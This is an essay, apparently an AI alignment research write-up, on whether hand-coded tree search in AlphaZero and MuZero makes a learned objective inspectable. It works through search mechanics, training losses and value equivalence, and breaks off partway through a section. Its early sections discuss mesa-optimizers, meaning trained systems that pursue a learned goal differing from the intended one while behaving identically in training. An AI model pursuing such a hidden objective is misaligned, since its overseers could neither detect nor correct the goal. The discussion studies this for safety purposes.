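# Does external tree search make an AI system's objective inspectable when its evaluators are learned?

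## The proposal to hard-code the search, and what it leaves learned

Tree search is a way for a computer program to choose an action. The program lays out possible sequences of future steps as a branching tree, scores the situations at the ends of the branches, and takes the step that leads towards the best scores. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s. For most of that time, people wrote both the search and the formula that scored a position, which might count a queen as nine pawns and deduct points for an exposed king. In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that kept a search written by programmers but took its scores from a neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function with numerical settings, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data.

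Suppose that a program of this kind gives up a rook and its engineers want to know why. They can open the search log, which records every position visited, its score, how often the search returned to each option and the move it chose. The log shows that the sacrifice led, after some moves, to a quiet position with a score of 0.62, while the safe alternative led to one with a score of 0.55. The engineers cannot tell from the log why the first position scores higher, because a network computed both scores from millions of unlabelled weights. It is therefore unclear whether they have learned the program's objective or only where it enters the calculation.

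### Searches that training might produce

The idea that this arrangement could help with safety comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is about a different concern, which is what happens when a trained network runs a search of its own.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by how a system works internally, regardless of its results. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs for one that worked. Most image classifiers are not optimizers either, since training has fitted them for low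 error but they run no search themselves. A planning program is an optimizer, and so is the training procedure, which searches through possible weights.

A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself runs a search or optimization towards an objective it acquired in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this objective the mesa-objective, and the criterion by which training selected the network the base objective. The two can differ because nobody writes the mesa-objective down. In the paper's example, an agent is trained to get through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects elsewhere, the agent may still go to the door, or it may fail to navigate at all. It may also navigate skilfully to the red objects, which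 worried Hubinger and colleagues because the agent would be using the skill it learned in training to pursue the wrong goal.

They put the difficulty in two lines of mathematics, which in slightly simplified notation read:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ is the weights, π is a policy (a rule that turns situations into actions) and E is an average over situations. The upper line describes training, which picks the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. The lower line describes the network, which picks the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the upper line. Training affects it only through behaviour, so training will not reject any O_mesa that yields good behaviour on the training data.

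On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described a maze with a green arrow at the exit. He pointed out that an agent heading for the arrow and an agent heading for the exit behave identically as long as the arrow stays at the exit. An inspector therefore cannot tell them apart by watching them in training and has to look at their internals. In an ordinary network, the internals are not divided into a search and a goal.

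### What hard-coding was supposed to do

The proposal takes up one short paragraph of the paper. Programmers would write the optimization algorithm, and "the learned algorithm provides only the objective function". In the two lines above, a person writes the lower argmax and training supplies the O inside it. The paper's example is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time and averages the scores found below each option. An external search is one that programmers wrote and that calls a trained network but is not part of its weights. The evaluator is whatever scores a state, step or plan during the search. It can be written code or a trained network, and in the proposal it is a network.

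Hubinger and colleagues claimed one benefit for this at that point in the paper: a system that already has a search might have less use for another one inside the network. The background is a toy model of where optimization happens. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of options. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a policy of its own. It can put everything into tuning the network for each situation, or it can spend f(x) bits on building an internal search that then contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation ends up with

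(P − f(x)) / N + x

In an invented example, P is 1,000, and building a search that adds 20 bits for each kind of situation uses 400 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each of them 100 bits, and building the search lowers that to 80. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives each of them 10 bits, and building the search raises that to 26. The two options are equal at 20 kinds. Varied tasks therefore favour a learned search, and board games are very varied.

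An external search supplies some bits of optimization in every situation without drawing on training. The formula alone does not show that this weakens the pressure to learn a search, because adding a constant to it does not change the best x. The argument also needs the paper's premise that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization. If the coded search covers most of that minimum, a learned search has little left to contribute. Where every further bit still wins games, some of the pressure would presumably remain. The paper claims only that the coded search "might" decrease the benefit, and it supports this with a theoretical argument, not an experiment.

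In a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the blog version of this part of the paper, one reader doubted the chess example. The reader noted that AlphaZero's search copes with new positions because the program has the exact rules of the game, so it can tell which moves are available and where they lead. In the video games Dota and StarCraft, where a system would have had to learn the rules as well, developers did not use the AlphaZero approach and left most of the optimization to training. The reader also expected that a big enough network could play chess well from a large collection of rules of thumb, without any search. A co-author replied that, as far as they knew, AlphaZero without its search played at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. If the reader was right, the pressure to learn search, which hard-coding relieves, may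 be weak, and the case for hard-coding has to rest on something else.

Later in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coding the optimization may let programmers specify or train the objective directly, where otherwise they could only select for behaviour and hope the objective was right. They imagine coupling a powerful hard-coded search to a network trained to predict the base objective. The gain is easiest to see in another of their examples, where a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that values pressing the button and an agent that values the lamp being on will both press the button as often as they can, so selecting for behaviour cannot distinguish them. But if a network is trained to predict the reward and places it at the moment of the press, its prediction is ten seconds early each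 time, and training corrects the error even though it would have led to good behaviour.

According to the same passage, however, a learned model of the base objective remains "underdetermined off-distribution" (in situations unlike those in the training data), and the approach "by itself does not guarantee robust alignment". For example, if every lamp in training was yellow, a network that predicts reward from yellow light makes no errors during training. The paper also did not claim that anyone could read the learned objective from the network's weights.

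### "How does this help?"

In a comment on the blog post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked how a hand-written optimizer would help if the objective was still learned, since the danger was supposed to lie in a wrong inner objective. The first reply was that the post argued only that hard-coding might prevent mesa-optimization, not that it would make the system's goal any better. Shah then asked whether anything important was true of a learned search with a learned objective that was not also true of a hard-coded search with a learned objective.

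Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, answered in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research (collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). Mikulik thought the main benefit of hard-coding the search was that it gives the programmer "more access and control" over the learned objective. Programmers could train the objective directly towards the goal they want, or force it to take a certain form. When the search is learned as well, they have fewer ways to influence the objective and do not know where it is. Mikulik asked which weights of an enormous mesa-optimizer would represent it. Shah replied that this made sense.

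The reply came with two substantial reservations. First, it assumes that the parts learn what the programmers intended, with no further mesa-optimization on top of the coded search. An evaluator is itself a trained network, so it might run some search of its own while computing a score. Whether real evaluators do so is an empirical question. Second, as the paper also notes, the learned objective may still be very wrong off-distribution.

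Mikulik also added a footnote about systems that learn their optimization procedure, but in a set-up that keeps track of the objective being optimized. For this discussion, Mikulik would count those as hard-coded. On that view, whether people wrote the search matters less than whether the design has a separate, known place for the objective. Such designs may perform less well. In another comment, Mikulik compared systems that people assemble from parts with assigned roles to systems that are one large, simply structured network. The assembled systems seemed more likely to represent their objectives explicitly and to be easier to interpret, but Mikulik expected the single networks to perform better, given enough computing power and other things being equal.

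### Three things called "the objective"

In a chess program with a learned evaluator, "the objective" can mean a written score, a training signal, or the score the program uses to choose moves. The exchange uses the term as though a system had only one objective.

The written score is a rule in code that gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training signal is whatever adjusts the weights. For a value network, which estimates the eventual result from a given state, the signal is the gap between the estimate and the actual result. The score used at the moment of choice is the number that the trained network gives to a position during the search. These three can differ. If someone trains a chess program's value network only on games between beginners, the written score stays the same, but the training signal now favours accurate forecasts of how beginners' games end. The search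 will then give high scores to positions in which beginners tend to win, including some that rely on an easily spotted trap, and the program will steer towards these positions even against a grandmaster.

*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) explains why the training signal cannot be treated as the score a system uses to choose actions. In the standard set-up, reward affects the policy only between actions, when training adjusts the weights. The policy then picks each action without access to the reward, so it cannot be pursuing the reward itself. At best, it has learned an accurate internal stand-in. Much of this also applies to an external search. Deleting all the training data in the middle of a game would not change the program's moves. However, the search can still use the written score, because when a line reaches checkmate, the rules can supply its value without an estimate.

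In the broad sense, a system's "objective" is what its choices are selected to score highly on. A claim about the objective is hard to check without knowing which of the three it refers to. "We know AlphaZero's objective is to win" is a claim about the written score, but the engineers with the lost rook were asking about the numbers 0.62 and 0.55.

### Evaluators that forecast and evaluators that define

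Mikulik noticed something similar in DQN. In this method, a network called the Q function estimates the total reward that will follow each available action, and a line of code picks the action with the highest estimate. Mikulik wrote that if the learning goes well, the Q function literally represents the agent's objective. Yet training selected the Q function for predicting reward accurately, not for getting reward.

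An evaluator like this is a forecasting evaluator, meaning it predicts a score that a written rule defines elsewhere. The value network in a chess program is another example. Anyone who distrusts its score of 0.62 for a position can play the position out many times and count the wins. The count depends on who is playing, so it does not prove the position's true worth, but it checks the score without relying on the network.

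A defining evaluator is a learned evaluator whose output is the system's only definition of success. For example, a program might search through drafts of a condolence letter and keep the one that scores highest with a network trained on people's choices between pairs of letters. The code contains no rule for what makes a good condolence letter. Similarly, the winner of a village baking contest is the cake the judge marks highest. People can dispute the mark, but the contest has no other result to appeal to.

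The boundary between the two kinds of evaluator is not sharp, because the letter-scoring network could also be said to forecast something, namely what people would choose. The developers can check its forecasts by asking more people, but they need new opinions for each new letter, and people may disagree or change their minds. In chess, the rules determine the result of any finished game at once. Even a written rule can specify a bad goal, however, and a forecasting evaluator can then predict very accurately a score that its designers should never have chosen.

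### Four tests

"Inspectable", like "objective", can mean several things. Here it means that an inspector can locate the objective, say what it rewards, predict how it will score new cases, and change it with known effect. Being able to do one of these does not guarantee being able to do the others.

Locating the objective means finding the part of the system whose output determines the choice. A person refused a bank loan faces this problem if they don't know whether the clerk, the manager or a scoring program made the decision. Mikulik's question about the weights of a mesa-optimizer is also about where the objective is located. In an external search, an inspector can look for the place in the code where the search receives scores.

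Stating what the objective rewards requires a description that a person can understand. A shop's loyalty scheme has one if its leaflet says that customers earn one point for every pound they spend. For the chess program, the description would have to refer to features of chess positions, such as safe kings, active rooks and far-advanced pawns, and match the numbers the network produces. "It estimates the chance of winning" describes what the network was trained to do, but not which features of a position raise the estimate.

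Prediction is possible without any such description. Parents often know which foods a small child will refuse without being able to name what those foods have in common. The test for an evaluator is whether the inspector can predict its scores on cases nobody has yet run through it, especially cases unlike the training data, where both the paper and Mikulik predicted trouble. Running the network on a position and reading the result is often useful but does not count as prediction.

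In Mikulik's reply, "control" means being able to change the objective with known effect. In an old chess program, an engineer who raised the value of a bishop from three pawns to three and a half knew exactly which scores would change and by how much, though not always which games the program would then win. An engineer can change a learned evaluator by retraining it on new data or altering its weights directly, but this counts as control only if the engineer can say beforehand which scores will change, in which direction, and which will stay the same.

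## AlphaZero: how learned scores become a chosen move

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns a value and a policy prior. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game for the player to move. The policy prior assigns a probability to each legal move and guides the search. Programmers wrote this search, which calls the network hundreds of times before each move and tallies the results. The program could also play without the search by choosing the move with the highest probability.

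DeepMind first used this version of MCTS in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that came out shortly before AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the steps in full, and AlphaZero uses them with few changes. The search runs repeated simulations, each of which normally adds one position to the tree. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

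### One simulation

Each simulation begins with the selection step, which starts at the current position, the root of the tree, and moves down. At each position already in the tree, the program picks a move using a formula that adds the move's average score so far to a bonus for promising moves with few visits. The step ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

The program then expands the tree by adding the new position and creating a record, with zero visits, for each legal move there. It runs the network on the position to get a value and the priors for the new records. If the game is over in that position, the code uses the actual result instead of a network value.

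In the backup step, the program retraces the path to the root. For each move on the path, it adds one to the visit count and includes the new value in the move's average. The value's sign flips at every step because the players alternate, and a position worth 0.5 to White is worth −0.5 to Black.

After the last simulation, the program plays the root move with the most visits. (In training, it picks a move at random in proportion to visits so that the games vary.) Choosing by visits is safer than choosing by average score, because one bad estimate can give a move with a single visit a high average. A move collects many visits only if it has a very high prior or its score stays high while the search tries the opponent's replies.

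### The selection rule

At a position s, the program picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

| Symbol | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| s, a | a position and a legal move in it | code: the rules of the game |
| c | weight of the exploration bonus | code |
| P(s,a) | prior probability of the move | learned: an output of the network |
| N(s,a) | visits to the move so far | counted by code, but learned numbers decide where the visits go |
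| N(s) | total visits at the position | counted by code |
| Q(s,a) | average score found below the move | averaged by code, mostly from network values |

The square root grows with every visit to the position, while the denominator grows only when the program tries this move. A neglected move's bonus therefore rises until the program tries it, which happens sooner if the move's prior is high.

An inspector can read c in the code, although people did not always choose it by hand. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings with an automatic procedure that looked for the best results in self-play. In MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, a formula sets c, which starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*). It passes 3 at about 100,000 visits. A recent chess program of the same type uses 1.5 in training and 1.0 in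 test matches (Braun, 2026, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*).

The code also has to supply a score for moves the search has not visited yet. AlphaGo Zero starts them at 0. Braun's program starts them somewhat below the estimate for the position before the move, so even its starting scores depend on the network.

### Two moves, eight simulations

Suppose that a position has two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with a prior of 0.4. Let c be 1.5, let a move without visits score 0, and count the root itself as one visit so that the bonus is not zero at the start. To keep the arithmetic short, every visit to A returns 0.2 and every visit to B returns 0.5. (In a real search, each visit would usually reach a new position and return a new value.) The selection rule then gives these totals:

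| Simulation | Total for A | Total for B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | A |
| 2 | 0.836 | 0.849 | B |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.020 | B |
| 4 | 1.100 | 0.900 | A |
| 5 | 0.871 | 0.947 | B |
| 6 | 0.935 | 0.867 | A |
| 7 | 0.795 | 0.897 | B |
| 8 | 0.836 | 0.839 | B |

In the fourth simulation, for example, A has one visit and the total is 4, so its score is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √4 / 2 = 1.1. At the end A has 3 visits and B has 5, so the program plays B, although the prior favoured A.

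If B's leaf value changes from 0.5 to 0 and nothing else changes, the same code gives A 6 visits and B 2, and the program plays A.

The prior can also determine which move is chosen. With priors of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B and the original leaf values, the first thirteen simulations all go to A, and the program doesn't try B until the fourteenth. A search of eight simulations would play A, and its log would contain no value for B.

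### What the log contains

AlphaGo Zero stores four numbers for each move in the tree: the visit count, the sum of the values found below the move, their average and the prior. Engineers can redo the search's arithmetic from a log of these numbers, the positions, the value at each leaf and the move played. They can confirm that B won by five visits to three and find out how far B's value would have to fall for A to win.

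A few details make this harder in practice. After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the relevant part of the old tree, so some visits come from earlier searches. It also randomly rotates or reflects the Go board before each evaluation and runs several simulations in parallel. The log also has to include these details, but engineers can record them.

A mistake in Braun's project shows why the numbers in the log should come from the program that plays. After each round of training, software copied the new weights into a faster, compiled version of the network. The copying tool reported success, but on 516 real positions the compiled version gave substantially different move probabilities from the original. Anyone studying the trained weights would have studied a different evaluator from the one choosing the moves. Braun now compares the outputs of the two versions.

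In the two-move example, the log is complete both times, but as with the rook sacrifice, it doesn't show why B was worth 0.5 in one search and 0 in the other. To find out, engineers would have to study the network itself, as McGrath and colleagues did in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

### How training produces the two outputs

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, using the search for both sides. For each position in these games, the program stores the share of visits that each move received and, once the game is over, the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the following sum, here in slightly rewritten form:

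(z − v)² − Σ share(a) · log P(a) + a penalty on large weights

The first term pulls the value v towards the result. Suppose the player to move won three quarters of games from a certain kind of position and lost the rest. The squared error is then smallest at v = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A value of 0.5 is therefore a forecast of the average result when this program, at about its current strength, plays both sides.

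Half wins and half draws also average 0.5. Braun's network outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search code subtracts the loss probability from the win probability. A certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing therefore both score 0. This risk neutrality is part of the program's objective, and an inspector can state it exactly because it is in the code.

The second term pulls the prior towards the search's visit counts. In the two-move example, the prior was 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the visit shares were 0.375 and 0.625. If training moved the prior all the way to those shares and the leaf values stayed the same, the next eight simulations would give A 2 visits and B 6. The prior thus stores how earlier searches divided their visits, including any visits that resulted from a wrong value. Further game results can correct the value, and later searches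 can then correct the prior.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, uses the same pair of targets (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025), as does the Go program KataGo (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

The value network is a forecasting evaluator, but some of the results it learns from are estimates, because AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its own values rated as lost. To limit mistaken resignations, DeepMind had it play a tenth of its games to the end and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won.

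Braun's program stops very long games and labels them with the search's estimate of the final position. It could have used an explicit rule instead, such as counting the pieces, but the search's estimate predicted the results better on 2,282 positions from games that had stopped early.

In an earlier version of the program, these labels harmed training. To save computing time, Braun had left late endgame positions out of the main training data and searched them only briefly. The program then failed to finish games it was winning, so 27–32% of games reached the length limit, and 36–38% of new training positions got their label from an estimate. These estimates came from shallow searches and were unreliable, which made the network worse at finishing games and left more of them unfinished. The rule for scoring a finished game was correct throughout, but too few games finished for it to be applied.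 The program recovered after Braun restored the endgame positions and ran a full search at the cut-off, although other settings changed at the same time.

### What the search maximizes

DeepMind designed the selection rule by hand, as a heuristic that worked. What it maximizes became clearer when Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, analysed it. They proved that the visit counts approximately solve this problem:

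maximize q·y − λ·KL(π, y) over all distributions y

Here y is any division of the simulations among the legal moves, with shares that add up to 1. The vector q holds the search's average score for each move, so q·y is the average score when moves occur with the shares in y. In the two-move example, q·y is 0.2 times A's share plus 0.5 times B's share. Without the other term, the best y would give B all the simulations.

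The vector π is the prior. KL(π, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the prior and equals Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/y(a)). It is 0 when y equals π and grows without limit as y's share for any move with a positive prior approaches 0. The multiplier λ sets how heavily departing from the prior counts against y. For N simulations and k legal moves, λ is c·√N/(k + N), about 0.42 in the example.

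Three candidates for y show the trade-off. Keeping the prior of 60% for A and 40% for B scores 0.32. Putting 95% on B raises the average score q·y to 0.485, but the penalty is about as large, so the total is about 0. The best solution, 43% for A and 57% for B, scores 0.35. To compare this with the search, Grill and colleagues add one visit to each move's count. The counts of 3 for A and 5 for B then become shares of 40% and 60%, close to the solution. When B's leaf value is 0, the solution is 70% for A and 30% for B, and the counts of 6 and 2 give the same shares.

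The proof treats the visit counts as if they could grow by tiny amounts. At every step, the selection rule picks the move for which a small increase in visits would raise the expression fastest. That move's share of the visits is never larger than its share in the exact solution. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, no move's share would be off by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), or 0.1 in the example. In a real search, the scores in q keep changing as the tree gets deeper, and the result is only approximate.

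The prior matters less in longer searches because λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With 800 simulations and the same leaf values, λ would be about 0.05 and the solution would give B 90%.

Grill and colleagues also replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the exact version did much better with 5 simulations per move, and the two versions performed comparably at around 24. This would be expected if the counts approximate the exact solution and get closer to it with more simulations. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several search rules in chess and small-board Go, using the same networks for each rule. The rules differed in playing strength, and a variant of AlphaZero's rule was never competitive with the paper's new one. Engineers can therefore change this part of the objective without changing the networks'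 weights.

The form of the search's objective is known. Although people wrote the code, finding the objective took some mathematics, which was possible because the search rule could be read. The contents of q and π are not known in the same way, because the prior π comes straight from the network and q is mostly an average of the network's values. The network's policy and value outputs can also contradict each other. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) shows a position in which AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move while its value output predicts a loss.

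### What the rules of the game settle

The rules of the game, not the network, determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move, and how a finished game is scored. AlphaZero's tree therefore contains only positions that could occur in a game. (MuZero's tree has no such guarantee, because it is built from learned predictions of what follows each move.) The engineers can check any line of play in AlphaZero's logs by setting it up on a board.

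Even here, the programmers made choices about scoring. They counted an AlphaZero chess game as a draw if it went on too long. They trained AlphaGo Zero under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a clear result wherever a game stops, but it played its test matches under Chinese rules. In both cases, the written score differed slightly from the official game's, and anyone could find the difference by reading the code or the paper.

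The rules can score a position only when the game has ended, and the search rarely gets that far. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply lead to about 900 positions, which is more than the program can visit in 800 simulations. The prior lets the program skip most of these and look deeper along a few lines, but Braun's self-play games lasted about 104 moves on average, counting both sides. Unless the game is nearly over or there is a quick checkmate, almost all the leaves are positions in unfinished games, and the program compares them by the network's forecasts. More simulations let the program apply those forecasts to later positions, but it still relies on them.

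Near the end of a game, a move's average can mix scores from the rules with forecasts from the network. Suppose ten simulations go through a move. Three end in a winning checkmate, which scores 1, and seven reach unfinished positions with a network value of 0.5. The move's average is (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.5)/10 = 0.65, and only three of the ten scores come from the rules. The seven forecasts stay in the average even if every later simulation ends in checkmate, although their weight shrinks as simulations are added.

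Traditional chess programs instead assume the best play by both sides and pass a single leaf's score up to the root. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that this method would also pass a learned evaluator's largest errors up to the root, whereas errors tend to cancel when AlphaZero averages over many positions.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo used the written score more directly. Besides using a value network, they played each leaf position out to the end with a fast, simple policy and scored the finished game by the rules. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts and relied on the network alone. It still won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, though its network and training method were also better.

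### How strong the network is without search

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* put AlphaZero without its search at about the level of an International Master. Researchers have since measured how well several programs play without search, using Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 75%. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in three forms. The first played the move with the highest prior. The second ran the value network on the position after each legal move and played the move that scored best, which is a search one move deep. The third used 400 simulations per move.

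| Program | Prior only | Value, one move ahead | With tree search | Ratings from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 (400 simulations) | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 (400 simulations) | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Braun's program, chess | 1,658 | – | 3,251 (100,000 simulations) | Braun |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3,055 | – | 5,185 (5 seconds per move) | Silver and colleagues |

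The ratings are comparable only within one source, because each source uses its own pool of opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' own searchless network, trained to imitate the scores of the chess engine Stockfish, was rated 2,895 against humans on Lichess but 2,299 against bots there. A bot that used only Leela's policy network reached over 2,600 on Lichess, according to Jenner and colleagues in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports a rating of 2,374 ± 37 for a newer searchless network in games between engines. The co-author's estimate is plausible, but these ratings do not translate directly into human titles.

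Within each source, search makes the program much stronger. AlphaZero's prior alone is rated 693 points below the full search, and would score about 2 points in 100 games against it. In Braun's tests, the gains shrank as the search grew. The program's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 2,456 with 100 simulations, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000.

However, the network plays well even without the search. Wang and colleagues compare the strength of KataGo's network alone to that of one of the 100 best players in Europe, though the program makes some startling blunders even with a deep search. A good part of the skill is therefore in the weights before the search begins, and no log records that part.

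A better network also makes the whole system stronger when the type of search stays the same. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new network design that raised Leela Chess Zero's rating by over 100 points, enough for tournament victories over Stockfish. Braun trained a network 13 times smaller to imitate the full network. With 100,000 simulations per move, the smaller network reached a rating of 2,873, about the same as the full network with 1,000 simulations.

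## MuZero: searching inside a learned model of the world

AlphaZero's search depends on code that works out which position follows each move. Programmers can write such code for chess, but not for a robot clearing a kitchen table. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, replaces that code with a network that predicts what each move leads to. The search procedure is almost the same as AlphaZero's. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where programs that plan ahead had previously done poorly.

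### Three functions and one loss

MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of a video game, into a latent state, which is a block of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy prior and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. With k counting the imagined steps, this gives

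s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. To simulate the moves "left, left, right", MuZero runs h once on the recent screens and then g three times, without generating any of the three screens that would follow.

For training, the program takes a position from a recorded game and the next five actions it actually played. It encodes only the first position, runs g five times with those actions, and compares the predictions with what happened. In simplified form, the loss is

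Σ over k = 0 to 5 of [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + a penalty on large weights

The reward target is the number of points the program received at that step. As in AlphaZero, the policy target is the share of search visits each move received, and the value target in a board game is the final result. In Atari, the value target is the points from the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. Training adjusts the weights of all three functions to reduce the sum of the reward, policy and value errors, which includes no term for the latent states.

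### What leaves the code

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two programs differ in where the model they search comes from, not in the search itself. That difference matters a lot to someone looking for the objective.

| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What follows a move | code | learned (g) |
| Legal moves in the current position | code | code |
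| Legal moves deeper in the tree | code | learned (a low prior for impossible moves) |
| Points scored along the way | none in board games | learned (g) |
| End of the game | code stops the line and scores it | learned (the line can continue, and f gives it a value) |
| Value of an unfinished position | learned | learned (f) |
| Selection, averaging and choice of move | code | code |

Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's never uses the written score, even when a line reaches checkmate. If engineers decide that a draw should count as a loss, they can edit one number in AlphaZero, and every drawn position the search reaches gets the new score at once, although the value network still needs retraining. The same edit doesn't affect MuZero's play until they retrain the network. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, lists reuse as an advantage of world models in general, because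 engineers can keep the model and give it a new goal. MuZero mostly lacks this advantage, since its model learns what matters for one particular score.

The code still fixes some of the objective. In Atari, it scores a line by adding the predicted rewards along it to the predicted value at its end, discounting each by a factor of 0.997 per step. If the network predicts rewards of 0 and 10 for two steps and a final value of 50, the line scores 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7. An inspector can calculate from the code that a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.74 of a point now, but the rewards and the final value all come from the network.

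Atari scores have no fixed range, so the code also rescales the averages, setting the lowest in the tree to 0 and the highest to 1. As a result, one wrong prediction can affect the choice between moves in a different part of the tree. Suppose two moves average 40 and 45 in a tree whose averages run from 10 to 60. After rescaling, their averages differ by 0.1. If a mistaken prediction elsewhere raises the maximum to 510, they differ by only 0.01, and the prior has more influence on the choice between them.

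The log includes the actions in every line. Engineers who have the real game can play the same actions in it and compare the real rewards with the predicted ones. To make the same check in the kitchen, they would have to let the robot try the actions.

### Value equivalence

MuZero's latent states do not have to depict anything because its training only requires correct predictions of rewards, values and policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a formal definition. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v at a state s is

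T v(s) = the average of r + γ · v(s′) when π chooses the action

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it gives the same updates as the environment for all of them. Fewer models qualify as the set grows. When it contains all policies and all functions, only a perfect model does.

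*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement. A model now qualifies if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in reality, and many models qualify even when the set contains every policy. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for each clean room, a model in which the wall clock runs backwards is as good for planning as an accurate one. More generally, the paper proves that if part of the state never affects any policy's value, a model can give that part any behaviour. It also proves that the best policy in such a model is the best in reality, and argues that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in this kind of equivalence.

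A state in MuZero's log that looks impossible is therefore not in itself evidence of a bad evaluation. However, planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the values are correct for all deterministic policies. If training leaves out the best one, the search may miss it. MuZero trains only on games that its own policies have played.

The individual numbers in a latent state don't have fixed meanings. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied MuZero-style learning in a classical control problem, where the program learns by predicting costs. They noted that rotating the latent states can leave the costs unchanged. If the cost is x² + y², for example, the states (3, 4) and (5, 0) both cost 25. An inspector who works out what the seventh number stands for in one trained model can't assume it stands for the same thing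 in another.

When outcomes are random, a model can also predict the correct value without predicting a realistic state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. MuZero's model is deterministic, so it can predict a single state worth 0.5, which is the right average although neither outcome looks like that. A model that samples its outcomes has a different problem. If it faithfully predicts 1 half the time and 0 half the time, its samples disagree with what actually happened half the time, and the average squared error is 0.5. Predicting 0.5 every time lowers the error to 0.25, so the loss is lower for the less faithful model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that with sampled outcomes MuZero's loss can produce wrong values even if the model of the world is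 perfect.

### Where the predicted values go wrong

He and colleagues tested whether trained MuZero models are value equivalent. They trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 for Breakout. Starting from states the agents had reached in play, the researchers compared the model's predicted rewards for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave.

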